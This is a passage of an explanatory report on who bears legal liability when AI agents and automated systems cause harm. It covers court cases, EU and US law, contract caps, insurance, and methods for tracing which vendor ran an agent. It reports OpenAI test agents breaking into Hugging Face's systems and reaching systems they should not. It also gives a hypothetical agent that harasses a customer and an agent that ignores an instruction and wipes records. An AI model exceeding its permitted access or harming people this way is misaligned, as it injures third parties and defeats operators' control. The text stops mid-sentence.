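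A claim can fail because the claimant can't prove causation, even when the defendant was obviously careless. In a civil case, the claimant normally has to show that the defendant's carelessness more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose a ransomware attack raises hospital deaths by 36%, roughly what Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay found. For every 100 patients who would have died anyway, 36 more die. The chance that the attack caused any one of the 136 deaths is 36/136, or about 26%. With no other evidence, all 136 families would lose, although the attack killed 36 of the patients. Statistics alone would meet the standard only if the attack more than doubled the risk of death.

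If an outsider hijacks a program, its operator can also argue that the criminal caused the harm. This argument is weak if the hijacking was a foreseeable result of the operator's carelessness, and operators have known for years that text on a web page can mislead an agent. But the claimant still has to show that a careful operator would have prevented the attack, which is hard because no developer has a complete defence.

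### Responsibility for one's tools

An employer usually has to pay for an employee's careless mistakes at work, even if it chose, trained and supervised the employee well. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. It requires an employee who committed a wrong, and a program cannot commit one because it is not a person.

If a bank clerk carelessly sends a customer's money to the wrong account, the customer only has to show that the clerk was careless to hold the bank liable. If a software agent makes the same mistake, the customer has to rely on the contract or show that the bank was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the agent. A company that replaces staff with programs could therefore have less liability for the same errors.

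Operators do worse when they argue that the program is a separate party. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounts for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline did not give the discount after travel, as stated on another page of the same site. When Moffatt sued, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told its customer.

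In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood Air Canada to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect customers to check one page against another. Moffatt received about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information, but the reasoning would apply at least as well to an agent that issues refunds itself.

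### Contracts that programs make

Programs can also bind their operators to contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person knew of the deal or reviewed it. If someone's shopping agent orders two water filters, that person has probably bought both. The act lets individuals undo certain mistakes they make when dealing with another party's program, such as typing 100 instead of 10 when the program gives them no chance to correct it. It is much less clear that this right covers a mistake by the buyer's own agent.

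When a price is absurd, a court may ask whether one side knew that the other had made a mistake. Singapore's highest court applied this test to software in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). A fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine had cut off its market prices, and a program run by the trading firm B2C2 sold ether at a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day.

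The majority held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from the writing of the program until the trades. B2C2's programmer had included the fallback price to protect the firm if data ran out, and did not know that anyone would trade at that price by mistake. Quoine had therefore broken its contract by reversing the trades. One judge dissented, arguing that any honest trader who saw the prices would have realised at once that something had gone wrong.

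The majority's test suits a program with fixed rules, but an AI agent may identify a price as absurd and buy anyway, in a situation its developer never considered. A court that looks only at what people knew would have to ignore the agent's written reasoning, even if it contained the words "this must be a mistake".

### Product liability

Product liability is the most important form of strict liability. The claimant has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the defendant was careless. American law recognizes three kinds of defect: manufacturing defects, in which one item differs from the intended design; design defects, which affect every item; and failures to warn. For design defects and failures to warn, the test a court applies can be close to the test for negligence.

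To bring a product liability claim over software, a claimant must first show that the software is a product. American courts traditionally treated software as a service or as information, unless it came inside a physical product such as a car. This is changing. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app to proceed. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brings together several lawsuits against OpenAI. The title only describes what the claimants allege, and no court has decided that ChatGPT is a defective product.

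The leading decided case on a partly autonomous product is *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped a phone, looked for it on the floor, ran a stop sign at more than 60 miles an hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

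Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that two alleged design defects were central to the case: Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and its system for checking that drivers paid attention was inadequate. The second was unusually easy to illustrate because the car measured attention by the force of hands on the steering wheel, and it had detected McGee's hands there during the 20 seconds before the crash.

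The claimants' expert, Mary Cummings, also found that the car had detected the stop sign about 61 metres ahead, as well as a pedestrian and a vehicle, but had neither warned McGee nor braked. At that speed, 61 metres takes just over two seconds. Tesla objected that Cummings could not say how the system should have worked. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) allowed the evidence, because in Florida it can be enough to show that a product failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. This rule helps people harmed by AI, since few of them could propose a better design.

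Under the same test, a company's advertising becomes evidence. Tesla claimed in a 2016 video that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, and had a strong case. McGee admitted driving carelessly and had a foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. But the judge ruled before the trial that this did not automatically make McGee solely responsible, according to *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025). In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at about $129 million, including over $42 million from Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million as punishment. McGee had already settled with the victims.

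Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would have received nothing, so the third party was, unusually, in a better legal position than the user.

The verdict is not yet final. The trial judge refused to overturn it, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and on 9 November 2026 it was still asking the appeals court to set the verdict aside, arguing that the driver's recklessness had caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

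### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product, while American courts are still divided on whether software is one. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and keeps their strict liability. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, and earlier products stay under the old rules. Free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business is exempt.

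A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, whether the product can keep learning after release, how it interacts with other products, and whether it meets cybersecurity requirements. A manufacturer that can still update its software is liable for later defects caused by an update or by the lack of one needed for safety. A hacker's contribution to the damage does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, and the manufacturer cannot exclude its liability by contract.

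Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

| Claimant's problem | What the directive provides |
|---|---|
| The company has the evidence | If the claim is plausible, the court can order disclosure. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes a defect. |
| The product broke a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The court presumes a defect. |
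| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The court presumes a defect. |
| The defect is established, but its link to the damage is not | The court presumes the link if the damage is typical of such a defect. |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult | The court presumes a defect, a link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely. |

The company can rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of AI models may well try this defence, since even they cannot fully explain their models' behaviour. But a developer that had seen similar behaviour in its own tests would have trouble making it.

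The directive's list of damage is much narrower than its list of defendants. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and data, except property used only for professional purposes and any data used professionally. Only human beings can claim. If an agent deleted someone's family photos, that person would be covered, but PocketOS, a company that lost business data, would not. The directive covers financial losses that follow from such damage, such as wages lost after an injury, but not purely financial loss. Leaks are not covered either, because the data has not been destroyed, though victims may have a claim under EU data protection law.

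The directive also does little about careless operators. It makes manufacturers liable and, in some circumstances, importers, sellers and anyone who substantially modifies a product. An operator that gives a sound agent far too much access falls into none of these groups. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, which would have made it easier to obtain evidence and to link a defendant's fault to an AI system's output. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims against operators.

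EU countries must also write the product directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania have done so and that twelve other countries have drafts. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only Hungary and Croatia in November, but Reed Smith gives the date and number of Lithuania's act, which parliament adopted in June. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the Irish government expected to meet the deadline but had not published a draft by 4 December. Where a country is late, a victim generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

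The UK is no longer bound by EU directives, although Northern Ireland must still implement this one. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, proposed treating software and AI systems as products. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date of the Commission's final report, after which the government would decide whether to legislate.

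### Computer crime and intent

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and thereby obtains information or causes damage. Prosecutors would have an obvious case against a person who did what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. When a program does it, the court has to decide who accessed the computer and what that person intended.

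Robert Tappan Morris, who released the 1988 worm, said he had not meant to damage anything. The law at the time punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and, by doing so, prevented their use and caused a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the harm as well as the access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court held that it applied only to the access, relying on Congress's removal of an earlier requirement that the person also intend the damage. Morris was therefore guilty even if the harm was an accident, and his sentence of probation, community service and a $10,050 fine stood.

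Congress has since changed the law so that the most serious damage offences require intent or recklessness about the damage, but a lesser offence still follows the Morris rule. Someone who sends an agent into another company's system without permission could commit this lesser offence if the agent unexpectedly wipes the data.

OpenAI's position was different, because there is no evidence that anyone there wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. Staff knew from the June alert that agents were reaching systems they should not, but carrying on despite a known risk is closer to recklessness than to intent. The law therefore works much better against abuse than against accidents. Victims can bring civil suits under it, but not for negligent software design.

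A case about who accesses a computer when an agent does the work reached an American appeals court in 2026. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's agents were not welcome, but Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic, which would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a temporary ban in March 2026.

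The court lifted the ban on 4 August. Its reasoning, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains, depended on how Perplexity had built the product:

1. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
2. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on where to click.
3. The user's browser, on the user's own computer, communicates with Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They concluded that the user was the one who accessed Amazon, so Amazon was unlikely to win on this claim. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's further attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case continues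 in the lower court.

The decision gives developers limited protection. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as saying they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant's actions on other grounds, including negligence. Many agents contact the target from the developer's own servers, and developers of those agents cannot count on the same result.

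Calling the agent a tool also moves responsibility to the user. This is more appropriate for a criminal who directs Claude Code at a government network than for a shopper who asks an assistant to buy socks. The judges interpreted the law narrowly because they worried about exposing such shoppers to criminal charges. But they noted that Amazon can restrict access through its terms of service, so a shopper who has never read those terms could be breaking a contract.

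### Consumer protection and the actions against OpenAI

Public authorities can act against businesses that mislead consumers or treat them unfairly, so victims do not have to bring every case themselves. The authorities often do not need to prove that a particular person suffered harm.

On 3 August 2026, the attorneys general of 15 US states wrote to OpenAI about the break-in at Hugging Face (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told the company to preserve its evidence and to stop tests that push models towards advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them responsibly. They alleged that OpenAI had ignored several warning signs, but said only that it "may have violated" state and federal law, and their letter was not a lawsuit or an order.

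California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes the case as the first by a state specifically over the cyberattacks. California argues that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems. It also argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, an old legal ground for suing over conduct that harms a whole community, such as polluting a river.

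The attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI said it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, although some news reports give that impression.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return any money or property it gained unfairly, and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court found 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities the state has named, the penalties would come to $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The state could try to count violations in other ways, but the court orders and the loss of profits would probably matter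 more. None of these remedies would pay for the machines Hugging Face had to rebuild.

The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. Incidents at other labs are evidence that the problem is common, but not that OpenAI took reasonable care. No court has ruled on either claim. The nuisance claim is less certain because California has to persuade the court that a danger to internet users in general is similar enough to the harms nuisance law usually covers.

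Florida's complaint against OpenAI includes claims of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. At least eight other states had already sued the company over what ChatGPT tells its users. These cases could settle whether a chatbot is a product, but they don't concern agents that act on other people's systems.

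The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. An inquiry does not establish that anyone broke the law, and private victims cannot sue under that ban.

### Who can actually recover a loss

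A victim's chances depend more on the kind of loss and on any contract with the operator than on how autonomous the program was:

| Victim | Most promising claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander injured by a partly automated car | Product liability or negligence, against the manufacturer or driver | Cost of expert evidence |
| Patient whose treatment a program delayed | Negligence, against the hospital or its supplier | Proving that the delay caused the harm |
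| Customer who relied on a company's program | Contract or careless misinformation, against the operator | The sum may be too small to justify a lawsuit |
| Person whose records leaked | Data protection law, particularly in Europe | Proving harm from the leak |
| Business whose own agent deleted its data | Contract, against the developer | The contract's terms |
| Company that someone else's agent broke into | Negligence, against the operator | Whether the operator owed it a duty of care |
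| Victim of automated fraud | Fraud, against the fraudster | Finding the fraudster |
| Stranger who lost only money | Usually none | The economic loss rule |

The economic loss rule prevents most people from suing in negligence over purely financial losses, that is, losses that don't result from injury to them or damage to their property. The California Supreme Court applied the rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). Gas had leaked from a storage site near Los Angeles for about four months, and thousands of residents moved out. Local businesses lost their customers and sued the gas company. The court rejected their claim, although it accepted that their losses were real.

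Its main concern was where liability would stop. If a shop can recover its lost sales, so might the shop's supplier, the supplier's employees and the café where they eat lunch. Courts make some exceptions, particularly for people who relied on information the defendant gave them, which is how Moffatt could recover the price difference on a plane ticket. In the United States and England, the exceptions rarely help someone who had no dealings with the operator. French law has no general rule against claims like the shop's.

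Connected sectors produce this kind of loss. A cloud outage that stops a shop from taking card payments damages no property, unlike a grid failure that spoils the food in its freezer. When CrowdStrike's faulty update grounded flights in 2024, passengers sued the company over their costs. A federal judge dismissed the case on a different ground, a law that limits claims about airline services.

The motorist in the insurance example is better off than most. If the insurer's program wrongly rejects the claim, the motorist can still sue the driver who hit the car for the repair and usually for the loss of its use. A shopkeeper who loses a day's sales to a cloud company's outage has nobody like that driver to sue, and will usually bear the loss even if the cloud company was plainly careless.

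## How contracts and insurance shift the loss

Even when the law makes a company liable for a loss, its insurer may pay, or a contract may require its supplier or customer to cover the cost. A contract can also stop a company from recovering money that the law would otherwise let it claim, which is usually what happens when a business's AI agent fails.

### Terms between developer and operator

Most operators accept the developer's standard terms without negotiating. After an accident, the important terms are disclaimers, caps on damages, indemnities and duties to supervise.

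A disclaimer withdraws promises about quality. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers get its models "as is", with no promise that the output is accurate or free of errors. The terms also cap the damages Anthropic has to pay at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude lost profits, revenue and data. A company that pays $500 a month and loses its customer database could recover at most $6,000, and possibly nothing.

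The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement has the same 12-month cap but lifts it for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, the January 2026 version keeps the cap.

Many agent features first reach customers as test versions, which have much lower liability limits. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap liability at $1,000, and Google Cloud's *Service Terms* cap it at $25,000. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI accepts no liability for test versions.

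An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's costs when a third party sues them. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to defend customers against claims that their services infringe copyright or other intellectual property. Neither makes a similar promise about an agent that deletes records or pays the wrong person.

Customers promise more in return. OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires them to cover claims related to any application they build on its models. Anthropic's customers must cover claims that arise from breaking its usage policy, and the cap does not apply to this duty. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) explains that this policy has required human oversight of high-impact decisions since 12 November 2026. A hospital that let Claude make such decisions alone could therefore have to pay for Anthropic's defence as well as its own, except to the extent that Anthropic was at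 fault in certain ways, such as by breaking the law.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) set out the duty to supervise most clearly. Customers are responsible for what their agents do, and must provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". Customers may struggle to show that they provided it, since many developers approve their agents' actions without looking closely.

### Who is "solely responsible"

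Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one of the biggest developers makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. This description fits Meta's new commercial terms, due to take effect on 30 October 2026, under which customers are "solely responsible for and assume any and all risks" of Meta's AI features (National Law Review, *Meta's New Commercial Terms*).

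The phrase is less unusual than the report suggests. OpenAI makes customers solely responsible for actions they take through apps connected to ChatGPT, and its 2025 agreement applies the same words to all use of the models' output. Anthropic's commercial terms don't contain the phrase, but they leave the customer to decide where a person should review the output. With the cap and the disclaimer, a customer who loses data is in much the same position under all three.

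The reasonable case for caps is that a developer sells the same model to a huge number of customers for modest fees and can't see what each one connects it to, while an operator knows what its data are worth and can keep a backup. The case is weaker when a fault in the model causes the loss, because only the developer can find and repair it. National Law Review makes this objection to Meta's terms, noting that the customer has the least insight into how the model behaves.

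Courts may get few chances to settle the matter, because Anthropic and OpenAI require customers to take most disputes to arbitration, which is usually private and creates no precedent. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that businesses also give up certain claims involving the AI agents they run in ChatGPT, although OpenAI narrowed this waiver in November after lawyers criticised it.

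### Where the limits stop

A contract binds only the people and companies that agreed to it. A patient who never accepted a developer's terms can therefore sue the developer for the full loss, if the law gives the patient a claim. The developer's contract with the operator then affects only how the two divide the cost.

Some limits on liability are also void between the parties. California law governs Anthropic's terms for most customers outside Europe, and it does not let people contract out of responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury. The state's Supreme Court held in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007) that a release generally cannot cover gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), it held that a cap on damages cannot protect a company that injures someone wilfully, but it left caps on ordinary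 breaches of contract in place.

In England, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and most other limits in its standard terms have to be reasonable. The EU's new product liability rules also override limits on claims by injured people. These laws protect people's health much better than companies' data, so limits on liability are strongest against data losses, the main kind of loss agents have caused so far.

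### Why agents are hard to insure

An insurer collects a premium from many customers and pays the few who have a loss. The premium has to cover the expected loss, the insurer's costs, and a margin for bad years.

Insurers can't reliably estimate the expected loss from agents because they have few past claims to go by. Suppose an insurer has covered 300 agents for a year each and has had no claims. If the true risk were 1% a year per agent, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no claims. For a possible loss of $2 million, the expected loss per agent could be anything from almost nothing to $20,000 a year. The record also becomes much less useful when the developer replaces the model.

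Insurers that cover cyberattacks partly get around this by checking a customer's defences. But in Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Erin Kenneally says standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company aims to supply insurers with better evidence, so it benefits if that figure is high.

A bigger problem is that many customers may claim at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss. It should expect 100 claims a year, or $100 million. How far a typical year strays from that number (the standard deviation) depends on the correlation ρ between any two customers' losses:

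√( *n* *p* (1 − *p*) (1 + (*n* − 1) ρ) )

where *n* is the number of customers and *p* the probability of a claim.

| Correlation | Typical deviation from 100 claims |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 315 |
| 1 | 995 |

With no correlation, the insurer would rarely need more than about $130 million to pay claims. A correlation of just 0.01 makes the typical deviation as large as the expected loss. At a correlation of 1, as when all the customers run the same model and a bad update breaks every agent, everyone claims in one year out of 100, which costs the insurer $10 billion, and nobody claims in the other 99.

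*The coverage gap*, by aicentral, cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. He thinks they could not manage thousands of claims caused by a fault in one widely used model. Such an event is plausible, since CrowdStrike's faulty update hit many companies at once in much the same way.

### What insurers exclude and what they sell

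Until recently, most insurance policies did not mention AI, and whether they covered losses from it depended on their general wording. Lawyers call this "silent AI" cover. For example, the law firm Fenwick says cyber policies could pay for a data breach involving an AI system, and technology policies could pay for software errors.

In late 2025, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard liability policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes the standard wording most US insurers use, introduced three optional AI exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, removes cover for injury, property damage and matters such as defamation when they arise from generative AI.

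The standard definition covers any system that learns from data and can create content or responses, including text and code. It would include an agent built on a language model, but not a program with fixed rules like Knight Capital's router. Berkley's own "absolute" exclusion is much broader and applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

The practical effect depends on the type of policy:

| Policy | What it normally covers | Position after an agent's failure |
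|---|---|---|
| General liability | Other people's injuries and damaged property | No cover if the insurer has added the broad exclusion; deleted data was usually outside the policy anyway |
| Technology errors | Customers' claims over faulty services | Often unclear; some insurers exclude AI |
| Cyber | Breaches and, often, income lost in an outage | May pay, but an accident without an attacker is less certain |
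| Dedicated AI | Losses from an AI system's poor performance | Pays if the failure meets the policy's conditions |

Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) argues that cyber or property insurance may still pay for business interruptions involving AI. Insurers may disagree when a customer makes a claim. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still did not address AI in September, which could lead to disputes. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were spreading and most customers had not checked their policies. These reports can both be true because insurers usually add exclusions when a policy comes up for renewal. John Doyle, the head of the broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad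 AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that cover legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, tests agents against its own safety standard and arranges insurance for them.

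Testing gives an insurer some of the evidence it lacks and gives an operator a reason to fix problems. But insurance that pays only when an agent's performance declines can leave a serious mistake uncovered. If an agent always had a one in 10,000 chance of deleting a database, its performance has not declined on the day it does so. The operator would need policy wording that covers a single serious mistake.

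### How Merck defeated an exclusion

The drugmaker Merck lost about $1.4 billion when NotPetya disabled some 40,000 of its computers in 2017. Its property insurance covered "all risks", including damage to data. Several insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded loss from "hostile or warlike action" by a government, and the US government had blamed the Russian military for the attack.

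An insurer that relies on an exclusion generally has to prove it applies, and courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, noting that insurers had kept the old wording although they knew states carried out cyberattacks. An appeals court agreed in May 2023. It held that the exclusion required some kind of military action and did not cover an attack delivered through a commercial supplier of accounting software, whoever was behind it. Merck settled with the remaining insurers, who had about $700 million at stake, in January 2024, before the state's highest court could hear the case.

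The new AI exclusions will be harder to defeat, because insurers wrote them with AI in mind. Disputes are more likely over borderline cases, such as a loss to which both an agent and an employee contributed. A presenter quoted in Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* thought the wording could become "a total exclusion for any loss where AI played a role". Insurers also tighten their policies after losing disputes. Since March 2023, Lloyd's has required new and renewed stand-alone cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks. A small business with no income also could not afford to argue for more than six years, as Merck did.

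### A clinic loses its bookings

Suppose an agent wipes a clinic's appointment records and causes a loss of $2 million. The clinic loses $1.6 million in income and repair costs. Patients whose treatment comes too late suffer $300,000 of harm, which the clinic has to compensate. Other patients lose a total of $100,000 in wages and travel costs, but each loses too little to sue.

The developer and the clinic are equally to blame, because the agent ignored an instruction and the clinic had no separate backup. Without a contract, each would bear half of the clinic's $1.9 million. But the contract caps the developer's liability to the clinic at $100,000, and the clinic's insurer excludes AI. The first row shows the result, and each later row changes one thing:

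| Terms | Clinic | Developer | Insurer | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $1.8 million | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Contract also excludes lost income and data | $1.9 million | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| No cap | $950,000 | $950,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Insurer covers AI in full | $0 | $100,000 | $1.8 million | $100,000 |
| Clinic has AI cover up to $1 million | $800,000 | $100,000 | $1 million | $100,000 |
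| Injured patients sue both, and each pays half | $1.65 million | $250,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

The figures leave out premiums and legal fees. The second row assumes that all of the clinic's losses are of the excluded kind. In the fourth row, the insurer pays the clinic and takes over its claim against the developer, but the cap also applies to the insurer, so it recovers only $100,000. Being unable to recover much of the loss from the developer gives insurers another reason to avoid covering agents.

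The clinic gains more from insurance than from removing the liability cap, and it can claim on the insurance without proving that the developer was at fault. Even the original $100,000 cap is generous for a business of this size. If the cap were set at one year's fees, the clinic would have to pay the developer $100,000 a year to get one that high.

In the last row, the cap does not limit the injured patients' claims because they never agreed to it. If the clinic had promised to indemnify the developer against those claims, however, the developer could recover its $150,000 from the clinic, which would restore the original division of the loss.

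The patients' share stays at $100,000 throughout only because the clinic can pay. If the loss bankrupted the clinic before it compensated anyone, and the injured patients could not recover from the developer, patients would bear $400,000. Compulsory insurance is meant to prevent this.

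## How harm is traced to a responsible party

Before suing or claiming on someone else's insurance, a victim has to know whose program did the damage. Jake Moffatt knew at once, because the chatbot ran on Air Canada's website. An agent that breaks into a server or sends abusive emails leaves plenty of evidence of what it did, but often nothing that identifies its operator.

### The attribution gap

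*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evidence is split between the victim and the vendor, the company that runs the AI model on its servers. The victim has the messages and network addresses and can see the damage, but can't tell which vendor to ask. The vendor has a record of each request to the model and the account that sent it. But it can't see what an agent does with the model's answers, so it can't tell from a complaint about an abusive email which of its many sessions to look at.

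Human attackers benefit from the same gap, and police have long traced them by combining records from several companies. Chocron and colleagues accept that this works for a single case, but expect agents to cause incidents faster than investigators can work through them. A similar backlog has already built up for software flaws. Reports of new flaws rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the US agency that analyses them fell further behind despite handling a record number.

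When Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026, it had a record of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and knew which credentials the attacker had touched. It did not know which AI model was responsible, or even whether it was a commercial model or one that anyone can download. According to the later reconstruction that Schneier quotes, the company pieced the actions together from logs in a computing environment that the agents had used for the attack, and compared them with its own server records.

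OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's security team to investigate agents inside its research systems, which seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. On 20 July the team found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on another online service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. It had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

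OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had stopped the attack before the two teams connected, so tracing the attack to its source did nothing to limit the damage. The tracing succeeded only because later test runs happened to set off an alert and OpenAI chose to tell Hugging Face what it had found, which a criminal would not have done.

### Planting a signal for the vendor to find

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the two halves on purpose. Suppose a company tells an agent to reduce cancellations, and the agent discovers that guilt works and begins to harass a customer. The procedure would be:

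1. The customer reports the messages to an authorised body, such as the police or an online platform's abuse team.
2. The body replies to the agent with a message that contains a signal, such as a made-up reference number, and notes the time.
3. It sends the signal and a short time span to every participating vendor.
4. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that span and lists any matches, together with their accounts.

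The vendor can then warn the operator, suspend the account, or give the authorities the operator's details if the law requires it.

When an agent doesn't accept messages, the authorised body has to predict where it will go next, for example to the next server in a series, and plant the signal there. If the body guesses wrong, it finds nothing, but it doesn't incriminate anyone.

The method doesn't require help from the operator or the agent, but it does require the vendor to keep records that link sessions to accounts, search them honestly, and avoid tipping off the operator. The signal also has to reach the model in a form the vendor can recognise.

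The simplest signal is an exact piece of text, such as a reference number, which the researchers call a lexical canary. It is enough to trace a careless operator who isn't trying to hide, but a criminal can remove it by running all incoming text through a program that rewords it. For such cases the researchers use semantic canaries, which are traits of the content, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page. Rewording usually leaves these intact, and an agent that ignores them does its job worse.

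Many conversations have an angry caller, so one trait is not enough to identify anyone. The authorised body therefore picks a secret combination of five traits from a list of 30, which allows 142,506 possible combinations. The vendor then looks for sessions that contain at least three or four of the five.

### How well the signals worked

The vendor's search for exact text found every reference code planted in conversations and in the hacking exercises. On web pages, the main risk was that ordinary processing would remove the code before it reached the model. When another AI model extracted the page's content first, the best-placed codes were still kept more than 60% of the time.

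Chocron and colleagues tested the traits on computer-generated conversations, real web pages, and an agent that solved hacking exercises. They also tried two ways of evading detection. In the first, a program reworded everything. In the second, it knew the full list of possible traits and rewrote each one it found. With five traits planted, the results were:

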